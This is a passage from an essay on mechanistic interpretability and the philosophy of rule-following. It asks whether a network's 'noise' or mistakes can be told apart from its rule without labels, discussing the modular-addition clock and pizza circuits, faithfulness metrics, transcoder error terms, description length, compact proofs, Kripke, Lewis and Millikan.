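Nanda and colleagues scored their ablations of the finished network by loss and accuracy. The table gives the losses in ten-millionths.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums that the last weights use | 1.2 |
| Remove every wave outside the key frequencies from the logits | 0.72 |
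| Restrict the neurons to the cosines and sines of *w*(*a* + *b*) | 0.55 |
| Replace the logits with ideal cosines | 0.47 |

The last three changes lower the loss by 70%, 77% and about 80%. Nanda and colleagues take such drops as confirmation, and they write that the 77% drop validates their account of how the neurons produce the logits. But the loss compares the outputs with the true sums. An exact reproduction of the network would leave the loss at 2.4, so the drop to 0.47 shows that the ideal cosines differ from the network and are closer to addition than it is. Substituting the 433 fitted formulas changes the loss least, and it is the only change in the table that makes the network worse at its task.

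The drops in loss reflect small changes in the logits. If a question has the average loss and one wrong answer has nearly all the remaining probability, that answer's logit is 15.2 below the right answer's in the original network and 16.9 below with ideal cosines. The fivefold drop in loss therefore corresponds to a gap only 11% wider, and multiplying all the logits by 1.11 would have the same effect without changing any answer.

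Large increases in loss are better evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed only the ten weighted sums, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 a network would get by spreading its probability evenly. The network therefore depends on those sums for its answers. Using the labels does not weaken this evidence. The finished network puts almost all its probability on the labelled answer, so loss and divergence differ by only a few ten-millionths. That difference is negligible compared with a rise to 5.27, but it is as large as the improvements in the table.

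In other networks, the two kinds of test disagree much more. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the clock description to tasks such as combining two rearrangements of five or six objects. It describes the networks as multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Turning the hand of a clock is a simple case of matrix multiplication. The next table shows three of the paper's networks. The last column gives the loss after everything except the terms in the description is removed from the neurons' activations.

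| Task | Logit variance explained | Loss of whole network | Loss with described terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 96.9% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| Rearranging five objects | 39.1% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rearranging six objects | 44.5% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For addition, the formula fits the logits well, but removing everything else raises the loss about 120,000-fold, to 0.023, which still corresponds to a probability of 98% on the right answer. The same thing happened in all four transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on this task. For the rearrangements, the formula misses more than half of the variance, yet removing everything else makes the networks much better at the task. Of the three descriptions, the one of the addition network ranks best by fit but worst by loss.

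Chughtai and colleagues attribute the poor fits to the neurons, which can only approximate multiplication and so leave by-products in the logits. They deny that this undermines their claim to understand the important algorithms. This is reasonable if the description is meant to explain which answers the networks give, but not if it is meant to explain the logits.

### What the label-free figures establish

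Much of Nanda and colleagues' evidence does not depend on labels. They fitted formulas to the network's numbers. They also broke the logits down into waves in the two inputs and found only twenty combinations of significant size, all at the five key frequencies. Knowing that the network was trained to add may have helped them guess the formulas, but it doesn't affect how well those formulas fit.

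These figures show that the network computes approximate cosines and sines of the summed angles and uses them to score its answers. A researcher could find this out without knowing where the network came from or what it was meant to do. The figures don't show that the unexplained 5% of the variance in the logits is a fault.

They also don't help much with the damaged copy. Suppose its logits for 68 + 57 are the usual cosines but peak at 20. The skeptic's description, with its special clause for this pair, then explains more of the variance than plain addition does, but only by about 0.01 percentage points, because the clause affects one of the 12,769 questions. A label-free fit therefore favours the skeptic, but by so little that most researchers would prefer the simpler formula.

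### A working circuit in a failing network

The choice of standard matters most in the middle of training, when the clocks already exist but the network still gets many unseen questions wrong. Nanda and colleagues tracked this stage with the *restricted loss*, which they computed by keeping only a constant and the twenty waves for the cosines and sines of *w*(*a* + *b*) in the logits. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall as the clocks improved, but the loss on unseen questions stayed flat.

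Chughtai and colleagues write that the general algorithm is at this point "heavily hampered by 'noise' from the memorized algorithm", with "noise" in quotation marks. The training labels can't justify that word, because the network answered all 3,830 training questions correctly at epoch 9,400. Chughtai and colleagues also call both kinds of circuit "valid solutions on the training distribution".

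About 4,400 of the unseen sums came out wrong, which is a reason to call the memorized material noise. But this reason assumes that addition is the standard for questions on which the training program had no labels. If some training labels are wrong, the standard matters even for the training questions. Suppose a network memorizes the wrong labels while also developing clocks that add. On the mislabelled questions, the memorized material produces the labelled answer, while the clocks push towards the actual sum. Whether the memorized material or the clocks count as noise then depends on whether the standard is addition or the labels.

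The memorized material later disappears, which could justify calling it a fault without using right answers. Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies because the finished network uses them, so they divided the half-trained network using hindsight rather than labels. However, the disappearance only shows that the material was temporary, and something temporary, like scaffolding on a building, isn't necessarily a fault.

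One can also call the memorized material a disturbance because it is a separate cause of the outputs, but this requires an assumption about where it lies. Chughtai and colleagues say that restricted loss isolates the general algorithm only if the memorized one has no "privileged subspace", meaning that it isn't concentrated in particular directions. The 21 terms that Nanda and colleagues kept would contain only about 0.16% of the memorized algorithm if it were spread evenly over all 12,769 waves in the inputs, but much of it if it were concentrated in those terms. Researchers can investigate where it lies without labels, but even if they separated the two algorithms cleanly, they wouldn't learn which was interfering with the other.

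Suppose that the clocks alone would have had 100% accuracy at epoch 9,400. They would have agreed with the whole network on only about 66% of questions, namely all the training questions and the 51% of the others that the network got right. The network would have contained a circuit that adds, even though the network itself output the wrong sum on about a third of the questions.

### How weak waves change the pizza algorithm

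The pizza formula's factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| is close to zero when the two inputs are almost opposite each other. Weak waves at twice each key frequency make up for this, which is why the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the logits of Yip and colleagues' pizza network, while the pizza formula explains 86%.

Yip and colleagues separated the main mechanism from the effect of these waves by splitting each neuron's response in two. Replacing a negative total *x* with zero is the same as averaging *x* with its absolute value:

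max(0, *x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2.

The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the contribution from the absolute values alone, while the clock formula explained 85%. The main mechanism therefore matched the paper's description.

The weak waves add to it as follows. A neuron that responds mainly to frequency 12 also responds a little to frequency 24, and its offset for the second wave is about 2φ + π, where φ is its offset for the first. Averaging the two inputs at the doubled frequency gives

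cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ + π).

This already contains the full angle *w*(*a* + *b*), so the neurons don't need to double it. Adding π reverses the sign. The *x*/2 half of the neuron's response passes the wave on unchanged, and the output weights multiply it by cos(*wc* + 2φ). With neurons at every offset, the total is

−½ cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) ∫ cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ) · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = −(π/2) cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

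Let *x* now stand for *w*(*a* − *b*)/2, and let *r* be the strength of the extra contribution relative to the main one. The score for answer *c* on this clock is then proportional to

(|cos *x*| − *r* cos 2*x*) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

If *r* is 0.42, for example, the bracket stays between 0.42 and 0.72, while without the extra wave it ranges from 0 to 1. The scores then depend much less on the distance between the inputs, which makes them more like the clock formula's. With this value of *r*, the clock formula would explain 99% of the variance and the pizza formula 82%, close to the measured 98% and 86%. So the pizza algorithm's steps, with this small addition, produce nearly the same logits as the clock algorithm.

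The pattern also appears in other networks. Across Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, the second-strongest wave had twice the main frequency in about 84% of the neurons. They discovered this wave's role by comparing two formulas with the logits, without using labels. An accuracy test might not have revealed it, because two inputs are rarely almost opposite on all four of the network's clocks.

Yip and colleagues say that the extra wave makes the model more robust, and one might naturally add that the wave repairs a defect. Both descriptions assume that a wide gap between the right answer and the other answers is desirable. One can report the same finding without that assumption by saying that the extra wave makes the gap between the highest logit and the others depend less on the distance between the inputs.

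### Axioms that need no labels

The axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* let researchers test a whole circuit description without labels. They treat the network as a chain of parts and the description as a chain of matching steps. One translation turns the network's activations into the description's terms, such as a list of cosines, and another turns those terms back into activations. For each part, four conditions must hold on all but a small share, ε, of the inputs:

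1. *Prefix equivalence:* if both chains run from the start up to this part, the network's translated activations equal the description's result.
2. *Component equivalence:* the same holds if the description's step starts from the network's own translated activations.
3. *Prefix replaceability:* if the description's steps replace every part of the network up to this one, the final output stays the same.
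4. *Component replaceability:* the output also stays the same if the description's step replaces this part alone.

The last two conditions refer to the unaltered network's output, whether or not it is correct, so the test data "need not be labeled".

The two prefix conditions catch errors that accumulate. If each of ten steps fails on a different 1% of inputs, each step passes a test that allows 1% errors, but the whole chain may fail on 10%. According to *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Nanda and colleagues offered evidence similar to the two component conditions but none for the two prefix conditions. The paper tests the prefix conditions on the addition network. There were no violations in the 8,939 questions outside the training set, which gives the reported ε of 0.000335, the upper end of a 95% confidence range.

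The perfect result depends on which values count as equal. For the middle step, which produces the cosines and sines of *w*(*a* + *b*), the paper counts two sets of values as equal if they have the same effect on the final answers of both the network and the description. When it rounds the values to one decimal place and requires them to match, ε rises to 1, the worst possible score. This is unsurprising, since all ten values must match and their typical errors are between 0.10 and 0.19. The description is therefore reliable about the answers but not about the cosines to one decimal place, and neither result depends on the correct sums.

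The same paper studies a network that does make mistakes, though it is right 99.76% of the time. The network receives logical formulas about five statements. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and the network has to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the statements satisfies every clause. In the paper's description, each of 34 neurons responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

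In the simpler of two versions of this description, the neurons together cover all 32 possible assignments, so the described function is identical to the task function and gives the right answer for every formula. Its answers differ from the network's on at most about 0.3% of the test formulas, and the network must be wrong in each of those cases. Under the axioms, these cases count against the description, even though a label-based test would have given it a perfect score and counted them as the network's errors.

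The more detailed version allows some assignments to switch a neuron off. It correctly predicts the state of all 34 neurons for about 82% of formulas, compared with 69% for the simpler version, but its final answers differ from the network's more often, on up to 1.3% of formulas. Researchers therefore have to decide whether it matters more for a description to match the network's neurons or its final answers.

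### Circuits in language models

Language models often give wrong answers, so it matters more whether researchers judge a circuit against the correct answers or against the model's own outputs. In research on these models, a circuit is usually a subset of the model's components, and researchers test it by disabling the rest. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes how well a circuit performs a task from how well it replicates the model. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) measures task performance by accuracy against the true answers, and replication by the divergence between the circuit's outputs and the model's.

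*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc. Its own definition starts from a score *m*, such as how much higher the right answer's logit is than a wrong answer's. The faithfulness of a circuit is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m*(nothing) is the score with every component disabled. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and a value of 1 means that it scores the same as the model. The benchmark calculates *f* for circuits of many sizes and draws a curve. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

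If a circuit outperforms its model, with an *f* of 1.2 for example, the extra 0.2 improves the performance ratio but worsens the distance. The ideal cosines similarly do better at addition than the network they describe. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance for explaining the full algorithm behind a model's behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

The method used to find a circuit can itself produce an idealized version of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that choosing the connections that raise performance most would give a better-performing circuit but discard important components whose effect is to lower performance. The circuit would then lack some causes of the model's errors, and would score higher on a performance test as a result.

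The circuit-model distance avoids this reward, but it still depends on labels, because *m* measures the preference for the right answer. It also relies on an average. Suppose the model's logit for the right answer is 3 above its logit for the wrong one on one question and 1 below it on another. The model gets the first right and the second wrong, and its average score is 1. A circuit that scores 1 on both questions gets both right, but its average is the same, so *f* is 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that averages can hide failures on individual inputs in this way. They could also hide the pattern in GPT-2 small, where a circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's right answers but few of its wrong ones.

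Even a faithful circuit may not be the one the model relies on. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit can support, but other components may compensate when the circuit is missing. It therefore also measures what happens when researchers disable the circuit and leave everything else intact.

### Error terms

Another way to handle residue is to keep it in the description as a separate term. Many researchers now replace a language model's layers of neurons with *transcoders*, separately trained networks that approximate each layer's output using a small number of active features that are easier to interpret. Because the approximation is never perfect, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual remedy of adding an error term equal to the layer's true output minus the transcoder's. This gives a *local replacement model*,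 which behaves exactly like the original on one input. The error terms are specific to that input, so the match doesn't carry over to others.

Researchers calculate an error term without assuming anything about right answers. They subtract the transcoder's output from the model's own output, and the calculation is the same whether the model is about to give a true answer or a false one. The model's output is the standard, so the error is the transcoder's. Calling the memorized material in the addition network "noise" is different, because it treats that material as the network's fault.

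The exact match is not evidence that the features describe the model well, because the error terms guarantee it. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give a local replacement model that matches exactly, since the error terms would make up the whole difference. The match also depends on other parts taken from the original model. For example, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a replacement model built from transcoders that span several layers takes its attention patterns from the original model's run on the same input.

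Researchers learn more by measuring what happens without the error terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes *reconstruction*, how closely a substitute reproduces a layer's output, from *replacement*, how closely the whole altered model matches the original. It measures the first by unexplained variance and the second partly by the divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Transcoders had mid-range unexplained variance, but their divergence was substantially higher than that of any alternative built from the model's own neurons. The size of a residue therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects the output.

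*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, discusses circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. Removing the error terms for the model's main stream of activations severely disrupts the model, so the part that researchers can interpret depends on those terms, which they can't interpret.

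## Compression as a way to separate rule from residue

An error term records what a description misses, but only after a researcher has chosen the description. A more ambitious approach is to choose the shortest complete description of what the network does. The part of that description that covers most cases is the rule, and the residue is whatever has to be listed separately. This is the most promising way to tell the two apart without knowing the right answers.

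### Two-part codes

The idea comes from the *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed in a series of papers starting in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that any regularity in data can be used to describe the data in fewer symbols. A one-line program can produce a string of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001. The results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

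In a *two-part code*, one first describes a hypothesis *H* and then uses it to describe the data *D*. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total length in bits:

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*).

One can describe scattered points by stating a curve and the correction needed at each point. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large corrections. Adding coefficients to the curve shrinks the corrections, to zero if it passes through every point, but the coefficients take bits to state too. The shortest total description usually combines a fairly simple curve with small corrections.

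Rissanen did not assume that any of the hypotheses is true. In this approach, noise is the number of bits one still needs to describe the data after stating the model, so it resembles unexplained variance. Grünwald adds that one can never rule out that another model would compress the same data well.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to neural networks by treating the network's own behaviour as the data. Neither of the principle's two terms involves labels. *L*(*H*) measures how complex an explanation is, and the other term measures its faithfulness by how much correction it needs to match the network.

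### Counting the bits

The toy network with 20 wrong answers is a good test case. Specifying one of 113 possible answers takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so a table that simply lists the network's 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits.

The alternative is to state addition and list the exceptions. In a typical programming language, the rule is (a+b)%113, where the percent sign means "take the remainder". That is nine characters, or 72 bits. Picking out one question takes log₂ 12,769 = 13.64 bits, and picking one of its 112 wrong answers takes 6.81. Twenty exceptions therefore cost about 410 bits, and the whole code comes to about 480, less than 1% of the table. (A complete code also needs a few bits to say how many exceptions there are. One can save 61 bits because the order of the list doesn't matter.)

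Other rules require much longer descriptions. A modular version of quus would disagree with the network on more than 9,000 questions, and listing those exceptions takes about 75,000 bits. Comparing description lengths therefore identifies addition without using any right answers, and it would have identified this version of quus if the network had computed that instead.

For the half-trained network at epoch 9,400, which got about 4,400 questions wrong, addition plus a list of the exceptions takes about 42,000 bits, still shorter than the bare table. But a training program with a fixed random seed may be shorter, and it recreates the network and all its answers, right and wrong. A 4-kilobyte program would take about 33,000 bits. By length alone, the rule would then be "train a network for 9,400 epochs", and there would be no residue.

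The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov noticed the general problem in 1965. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) recounts that he pointed out that some objects have very short programs that take unrealistically long to run. He planned to study how the length of the shortest program depends on how difficult the computation is allowed to be. A time limit that allows a sum but not 9,400 rounds of training would restore addition. Someone has to choose the limit, but they can do so without knowing the right answers.

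### Where the rule ends

The skeptic can accept every number in this calculation and put the 20 exceptions into the rule. The rule then takes 480 bits, nothing is left over, and the total is the same. Total length therefore favours addition over a bare table, but it doesn't distinguish "addition with 20 exceptions" from "a function that is almost addition, without exceptions".

Kolmogorov discussed codes of this kind in a 1974 talk. The first part describes a set that contains the data, and the second gives the data's position in that set. For the toy network, the set could be all the tables that differ from addition in exactly 20 places. It could also contain only the network's own table, in which case the second part takes no bits. Semenov and colleagues call that choice "too specific", because it makes random peculiarities part of the model. To avoid this, they take the description with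 the shortest first part among all those of nearly minimal length. This makes addition the rule and the list the residue. According to the survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), the two parts describe the regular and irregular aspects of the data, respectively.

Statisticians have a good reason for this convention, because they want to predict new data and the peculiarities of one sample are unlikely to recur in the next. But the toy network gives the same 20 answers every time, and there are no further questions to predict. Its exceptions recur as reliably as its sums, so the only justification for the convention here is that a short rule is convenient.

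Gauderis and colleagues instead let the user decide how much mismatch to tolerate between an explanation and the network's behaviour, since that behaviour contains no measurement error. They then look for the simplest explanation within that limit. The toy network departs from addition on 0.16% of questions, so addition is acceptable at a tolerance of 0.2% but not at 0.1%.

### Irregular answers and mistakes

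Wherever one draws the line between rule and exceptions, the exceptions remain in the code, because without them it would describe a different function. The code marks them as irregular, but not as mistakes.

An engineer could have built the toy network to give exactly those 20 answers, as a hidden signature for recognising copies. A good signature looks random so that nobody can guess it. The network's table and its shortest code would be the same as before, but the 20 answers, which are the hardest part to compress, would be the part the engineer planned most carefully.

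Mistakes can also be perfectly regular. When Smith adds two numbers below 100, the short clause "subtract 10 if the last digits add up to 10 or more" covers every sum on which Smith forgets to carry. The shortest code puts this clause in the rule and leaves no residue, so it treats Smith's wrong answers as no less regular than the right ones, much as simple dispositionalism did.

GPT-J's wrong sums are an intermediate case. So many of them are exactly 10 too low that a code can specify this error in about 1.1 bits, compared with 7.6 bits if every sum from 0 to 198 were equally likely. A network's errors therefore add less to the residue when they are more systematic.

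### Which language measures the length

Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. The skeptic could invent a programming language with a one-symbol command for the toy network's exact table. In that language, the network's function is as simple as possible, and addition is that function with 20 corrections.

The *invariance theorem*, a standard result, limits this freedom. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. But Grünwald notes that the theorem is of little use for small data sets. Here, a translation between the skeptic's language and an ordinary one has to include the list of exceptions, so the constant is several hundred bits, about the length of the whole code.

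A counting argument is more effective against the skeptic. More than 10¹⁰⁴ tables differ from addition on exactly 20 questions, but only about 10³⁰ descriptions are shorter than 100 bits. A language fixed before the network exists will almost certainly have no short description of this particular table, unless the exceptions have a pattern. The skeptic's language can describe the table briefly only because the skeptic built the exceptions into it.

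Ordinary languages include a plus sign because people add. But a language that could only count could still define addition with a short program, and the advantage over the bare table is more than 86,000 bits.

Kripke rejected the appeal to simplicity. He mentioned that a Martian might find quus simpler than plus, but his main objection was that simplicity can only help choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the skeptic denies that there is a fact about what the person meant. He also objected, as did the philosopher Crispin Wright, that people don't work out what they mean by looking for the simplest explanation of their past answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the appeal to simplicity makes it mysterious how speakers know what they mean.

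The objection about self-knowledge is weak for the toy network, because nobody needs to assume that the network knows what it is computing. Kripke's main objection is weaker too, since there is a fact about how long the table's shortest description is in a fixed language. But that fact depends only on the answers the table contains, so it does not establish which answers the table should contain.

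### Lewis on natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis proposed something like a privileged language in 1983. He held that some properties are more *natural* than others, in that things that share them really are alike. Electric charge is perfectly natural. Adding is less natural, but quadding (computing quus) is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two different procedures with an "or". On this view, the person means addition, because adding large numbers is going on in the same way.

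On the usual interpretation of Lewis, a word means the most natural property that is "more-or-less consistent" with how people use it, though Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, reports a dispute over whether Lewis gave naturalness such a central role. In Kripke's example, both plus and quus fit everything the person has said, so naturalness is needed only to choose between them. The toy network has answered every question, and addition conflicts with 20 of its answers. Lewis's proposal helps here only if "more-or-less" permits 20 conflicts, which again raises the question of how much misfit to accept in return for a simpler rule.

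It is also unclear whether naturalness applies to arithmetic. In a passage from *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both the properties in scientific laws and mathematical functions. According to Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, philosophers who accept Lewis's claim about predicates disagree over whether logical words also have more and less natural meanings. This matters for quadding because Lewis's complaint about it relies on counting an "or". Description length does apply to functions, but it can't replace naturalness by itself, because it depends on a choice of language, and natural properties were supposed to supply that language.

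### Compressing the steps

The shortest code for the outputs of a modular addition network contains no cosines. It depends only on the answers, so it would be the same whether the network used the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or a lookup table. Separating rule from residue in the network's steps therefore requires compressing the numbers inside it.

The addition network produces about 1.44 million logits, 113 for each question. If both the logits and the formula's errors are assumed to follow a bell curve, a formula that explains 95% of the variance saves ½ log₂(1/0.05) = 2.16 bits per logit, or about 3.1 million bits in total. Stating five frequencies and five weights takes far fewer bits than that, so the cosines belong in the code. Most of the code is still residue, however, because a logit recorded to a thousandth of its standard deviation takes about 12 bits without the formula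 and 9.9 with it.

A shorter description of a network's outputs can even be wrong about the steps that produced them. The clock formula fits the logits of Yip and colleagues' pizza network better than the pizza formula does, and so saves a further 1.4 bits per logit. Anyone choosing between the formulas only by how well they compress the logits would therefore have picked the clock, although the network works mainly by the pizza algorithm.

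The choice of mathematical basis, the set of elementary waves used to describe the numbers, has a larger effect. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer of the same design as the addition network to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found that such networks use waves of all frequencies, with no simple pattern, and Nguyen found the same when treating the inputs in their usual order (1, 2, 3 and so on).

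He then reordered them by their *discrete logarithm*. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. For example, 27 is 3³, 7 is 3⁸ and 76 is 3¹¹. Multiplying numbers means adding their exponents, so 27 × 7 gives 76. In the new order, the network turned out to add angles on clocks, as the addition network does.

| Measure | Usual order | Order by exponent |
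|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the input waves (0 = evenly spread, 1 = all in one) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

A researcher who used only the usual order might have dismissed nearly all of this structure as noise. The case confirms Grünwald's warning that there may always be another model that compresses what looks random.

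Some bases are still better than others, because they take less information to specify. Rearranging the inputs can make almost any set of numbers look orderly, but specifying an arbitrary arrangement of 112 numbers takes about 606 bits. Specifying the order by exponent takes only the number 3 and a short instruction. Nguyen did use the task to choose a basis, picking the one that suits multiplication. But the measurements in the table don't use the labels, so they would have been the same if he had found the order by accident.

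In larger networks, researchers don't yet agree on what to count. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses minimum description length to motivate splitting a network's weights into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this approach to a language model with 67 million weights, and warns that one could cheat by inventing a separate piece for every input that produces the right output for that input alone. Each run of the model would then need only one piece, but the pieces would form a giant lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model works.

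To prevent this, the researchers also require that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leave the output roughly the same. If applied too strictly, this test can reject good descriptions, because some unusual combinations turn small irregularities in the unneeded pieces into large changes in the output. The researchers have not settled how strict the test should be, and they have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

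### The price of a proof

Another way to measure an explanation of a network is by how much it shortens a proof about the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs establishes its exact accuracy. A proof can be shorter if it uses the explanation that these networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to, because the researchers can then check many inputs together. For anything the explanation leaves out, they assume the worst possible effect on accuracy.

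| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | at least 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | at least 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | at least 70.2% |

A better explanation allows a shorter proof of a given bound. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for the networks that more closely fitted a key part of the explanation.

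The bound concerns accuracy, so it again depends on the labels, and "worst" is measured against the right answers. But Gross and colleagues define the bound for any score, so one could instead prove a bound on how often the network agrees with the described function. In their experiment the bound would be the same, because the described function and the task function both return the largest number.

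For the toy network, the two bounds would differ. A proof could establish at most 99.84% accuracy at addition. It could establish 100% agreement with the skeptic's function, but only by also checking the 20 exceptions. This is the same choice between a short rule and a long list, now measured in operations instead of bits. Without the labels, a compact proof measures how well a description fits the network, and no output counts as wrong any longer.

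The main obstacle to short proofs was unexplained residue. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the proof useless. The bounds on the pizza network's rectangles were too high for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues describe such residue as parts that defy understanding and "appear to us as 'noise'". This definition depends on what researchers understand, not on the network's purpose.

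Better understanding can therefore reveal structure in what looked like noise. Chughtai and colleagues' formula explained less than half of the variance in the logits of their rearrangement networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that their work and others' had missed much of the internal structure, and used compact proofs to confirm a fuller explanation for a large share of the networks it studied. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation.

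### Explanations already in the network

Researchers can use compression and compact proofs to rank the descriptions they propose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these descriptions also have something to match, because a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the *ur-explanation* and define it as the idealized explanation in terms of the structures the network has learned. By structure they mean compressibility, though they add that a compressed file isn't necessarily easier to understand than the original.

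Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a description *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. A description that matches only the outputs is *behaviourally* faithful. They also argue that each network has a single ur-explanation. If so, choosing between the clock and the pizza is not a matter of taste and requires no labels. They separately conjecture that people can understand at least the algorithms that let networks handle new inputs, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

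The word "idealized" in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition leaves open what one may omit. They accept that networks may have memorized some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, and the weights responsible for those are as much a part of the network as any others. Whatever produces 109 for 68 + 57 in the toy network belongs in the ur-explanation if it has compressible structure. If it has none, one could perhaps idealize it away, but only because it is irregular. A researcher's description of the network is mistaken if it doesn't match the ur-explanation, but the ur-explanation provides no standard by which the network itself is mistaken about 68 + 57.

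## Design, training and use as sources of a standard

Neither a network's weights nor the shortest description of its outputs shows whether it should have given a different answer. The people who build, train and use networks often have firm views about what the right answer is, so the standard that makes an answer a mistake may come from them. It could also come from the training process, or from the job one part of a network does for the rest.

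### What the designers wanted

Unlike Kripke's machine that fell from the sky, an ordinary calculator has designers. If they intended it to add, 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57, whatever its mechanism does. The skeptic can still ask what made the designers mean addition, but that is the original puzzle about people, and the calculator example adds no new difficulty.

The designers of the addition network wanted it to add modulo 113, and by that standard the damaged copy is wrong to output 20 for 68 + 57. But that standard lies outside the circuit. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, the network would work the same way, but nobody would have intended it to add.

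Designers can also intend a network to reach its answers by particular steps. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) discusses a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the colour of the background, because the wolves in its training photographs often stood in snow. The paper calls this an *error of justification*, since the classifier's correct answers relied on the wrong feature. Nobody who trained the addition network required it to use exact cosines, so its irregular waves are not errors of this kind.

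The designers' intention is less helpful for language models. GPT-J's developers trained it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and sums were a tiny part of that collection. The right sum is usually the most likely continuation, but if the preceding text is a careless pupil's homework, a wrong sum might be the better prediction. Whether GPT-J's 1,950 wrong sums count as mistakes therefore depends mostly on what its users were asking for.

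### What training selected

Burgess points out that "function" can mean either an activity or a purpose. Pumping blood is the purpose of the Jarvik artificial heart, because its inventor designed it for that. A natural heart also pumps blood, but Burgess holds that if it is a product of natural selection, pumping is only its activity, because nobody intended it for anything.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that natural selection supplies purposes. On her theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why earlier organisms with that trait survived and reproduced. Hearts are for pumping because pumping kept earlier animals alive. A heart that stops still has that function, so one can say that it has failed. Millikan answered Kripke's skeptic in 1990 with the example of male hoverflies, which intercept passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the target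 moves across their field of view. One can invent a quus-like rule that differs from this one only at speeds no ancestral male ever met. Millikan replies that the ancestors succeeded because they conformed to the ordinary rule, and that the invented exception explains none of their success.

Training resembles selection in some ways, since the clocks in the addition network exist because they helped to produce the labelled answers. On a theory like Millikan's, helping to produce those answers is their function, and the clocks in a damaged copy that outputs 20 for 68 + 57 fail to perform that function. Millikan's theory concerns things that reproduce, while training repeatedly alters a single network, but one could extend the theory to cover whatever persists because of its effects.

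A harder problem is that training selected for answers to only 3,830 questions. If 68 + 57 was not among them, nothing selected for 12 as its answer. The hoverfly reply suggests a solution. The clocks produced the 3,830 labelled answers by adding angles, which also gives 12 for 68 + 57.

The skeptic can object that the network's slightly irregular waves produced those answers, and that exact cosines never existed in it. But when Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with ideal cosines, the loss fell by about 80%, so the irregularities as a whole did not help the finished network match its labels. Measuring the loss against the labels is appropriate here because the question is what training rewarded.

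Selection during training gives a better-founded standard of correctness than the circuit alone can, and it partly justifies the idealization. But the standard still comes from outside the finished circuit. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, they would have no history of selection and so no function of this kind, even though no experiment on the two networks could tell them apart. Selection also favors outputs that match the training labels, whether or not the labels are true.

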